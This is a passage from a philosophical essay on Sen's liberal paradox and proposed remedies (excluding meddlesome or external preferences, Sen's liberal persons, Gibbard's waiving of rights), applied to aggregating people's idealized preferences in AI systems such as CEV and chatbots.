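The encyclopedia calls preferences like those of Lewd and Prude "meddlesome", and cites several authors who avoid the theorem by excluding such preferences. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's choices. Better knowledge of other people's lives might well encourage that respect.

However, some preferences about other people's lives don't rest on factual mistakes. Prude might know exactly how the book affects Lewd and still believe that reading it is wrong. Accepting that everyone has equal worth might not change his mind either. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) cites Larry Alexander's observation that people can hold moral views about sexuality or gender roles without thinking that some people are worth less than others.

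Kindness can cause the same conflict. Two friends who both enjoy smoking may each care more about the other's health than about their own pleasure. Their preferences would follow the pattern in the table, and understanding each other better could make them care even more. Sympathy might lead a high-income student to want the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, and it could also give her views about how other people live. So reflection seems unlikely to remove all such preferences, though it might remove enough to break unanimity in most cases.

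People may also disagree about how to describe a private matter. Prude may regard what Lewd calls an evening with a novel as a threat to public morals. The science blog Mapping Ignorance describes a result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who let each person understand the same events differently. Chung proved that rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition in this case, although some had hoped that allowing such differences would soften Sen's paradox.

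Another drawback of relying on reflection is that it makes one person's liberty depend on what other people come to want. Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom treats this dependence as a loss of freedom, even if the others turn out to be kind. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) shows that this account faces its own version of Sen's conflict, and that restricting people's preferences does not easily resolve it.

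### Restricting what counts

If meddlesome preferences survive reflection, a designer could leave them out when combining people's orderings, and Chang discusses several proposals for doing so. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin separates personal preferences, about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about other people's. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin would ignore the preference in the second case, since otherwise a person's prospects would depend on how much others respect her. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who have them.

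For idealized orderings, Dworkin's filter would remove too much. The wish that a machine not turn other people into paperclips is an external preference, and CEV is meant to collect wishes of this kind. A designer could restrict the filter to private matters, but she would then have to decide which matters are private, because the orderings don't contain that information.

In 1976 Sen proposed letting people decide which of their own preferences should count. He called a person liberal if she wants her preferences to count only when they are compatible with everybody's choices about their own private matters. If the rights don't clash with each other, one liberal person is enough to avoid the conflict, because the unanimity condition applies only when everybody's preference counts. Suppose Prude is liberal. He still prefers reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, but he doesn't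 want this preference to override Lewd's right. The rights rank "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last, so Lewd reads the book.

This weakens the Pareto condition even when everyone is fully informed. Lewd and Prude can agree that Prude should read the book without either being mistaken, even though Lewd wants to spread its influence and Prude wants to contain it. Chang quotes Sen's conclusion that the Pareto principle is unacceptable "as a universal rule", but notes that Sen also concedes that a community's unanimous preferences have a strong claim to respect.

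Sen's remedy requires the process that computes idealized orderings to also determine which preferences people want to count. If eight billion people reflected, at least one would very likely be liberal in Sen's sense, but it is less clear why that one person's restraint should settle the matter for everyone else.

### Letting people waive their rights

Gibbard's 1974 remedy keeps the Pareto condition and lets people waive their rights. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book himself, whereas under Sen's remedy Lewd reads it.

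The passage that Crooked Timber quotes questions whether it is illiberal for Prude to read the book if both men agree to it. It calls this their "joint first preference", although Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Chang also defends rights that people can give up. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had argued that any principle of fairness that depends on more than people's utilities must sometimes make everybody worse off. Chang replies that a theory can give unanimous preferences priority and apply its principles of fairness only when people disagree.

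However, a person has to act to waive a right, and a system can compute someone's ordering without that person doing anything. Prude's ordering shows that he would rather read the book than leave it to Lewd, but not that he has agreed to a deal. He might refuse on principle, and even if he accepted, he would want to stop reading as soon as Lewd had given up the book. If a system made him read it because his ordering implied that he ought to waive his right, it would be treating a prediction as consent.

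A system could instead leave private matters to the people concerned. The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces this approach to a 1974 argument by Robert Nozick, which later authors developed using game theory. On this view, a right gives someone control over a private matter but does not determine how society ranks the outcomes. The collective ranking would contain no cycle, because it would no longer have to follow each user's preference about her own chatbot. But the two users in the table would each choose a partisan chatbot, although both would prefer that neither had one.

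They could avoid this by agreeing to give up their partisan chatbots. A system with access to both preference orderings could suggest the deal and enforce it if they accepted. If they bargained over the terms themselves, they would have the same reason to bluff as the delegates in a moral parliament.
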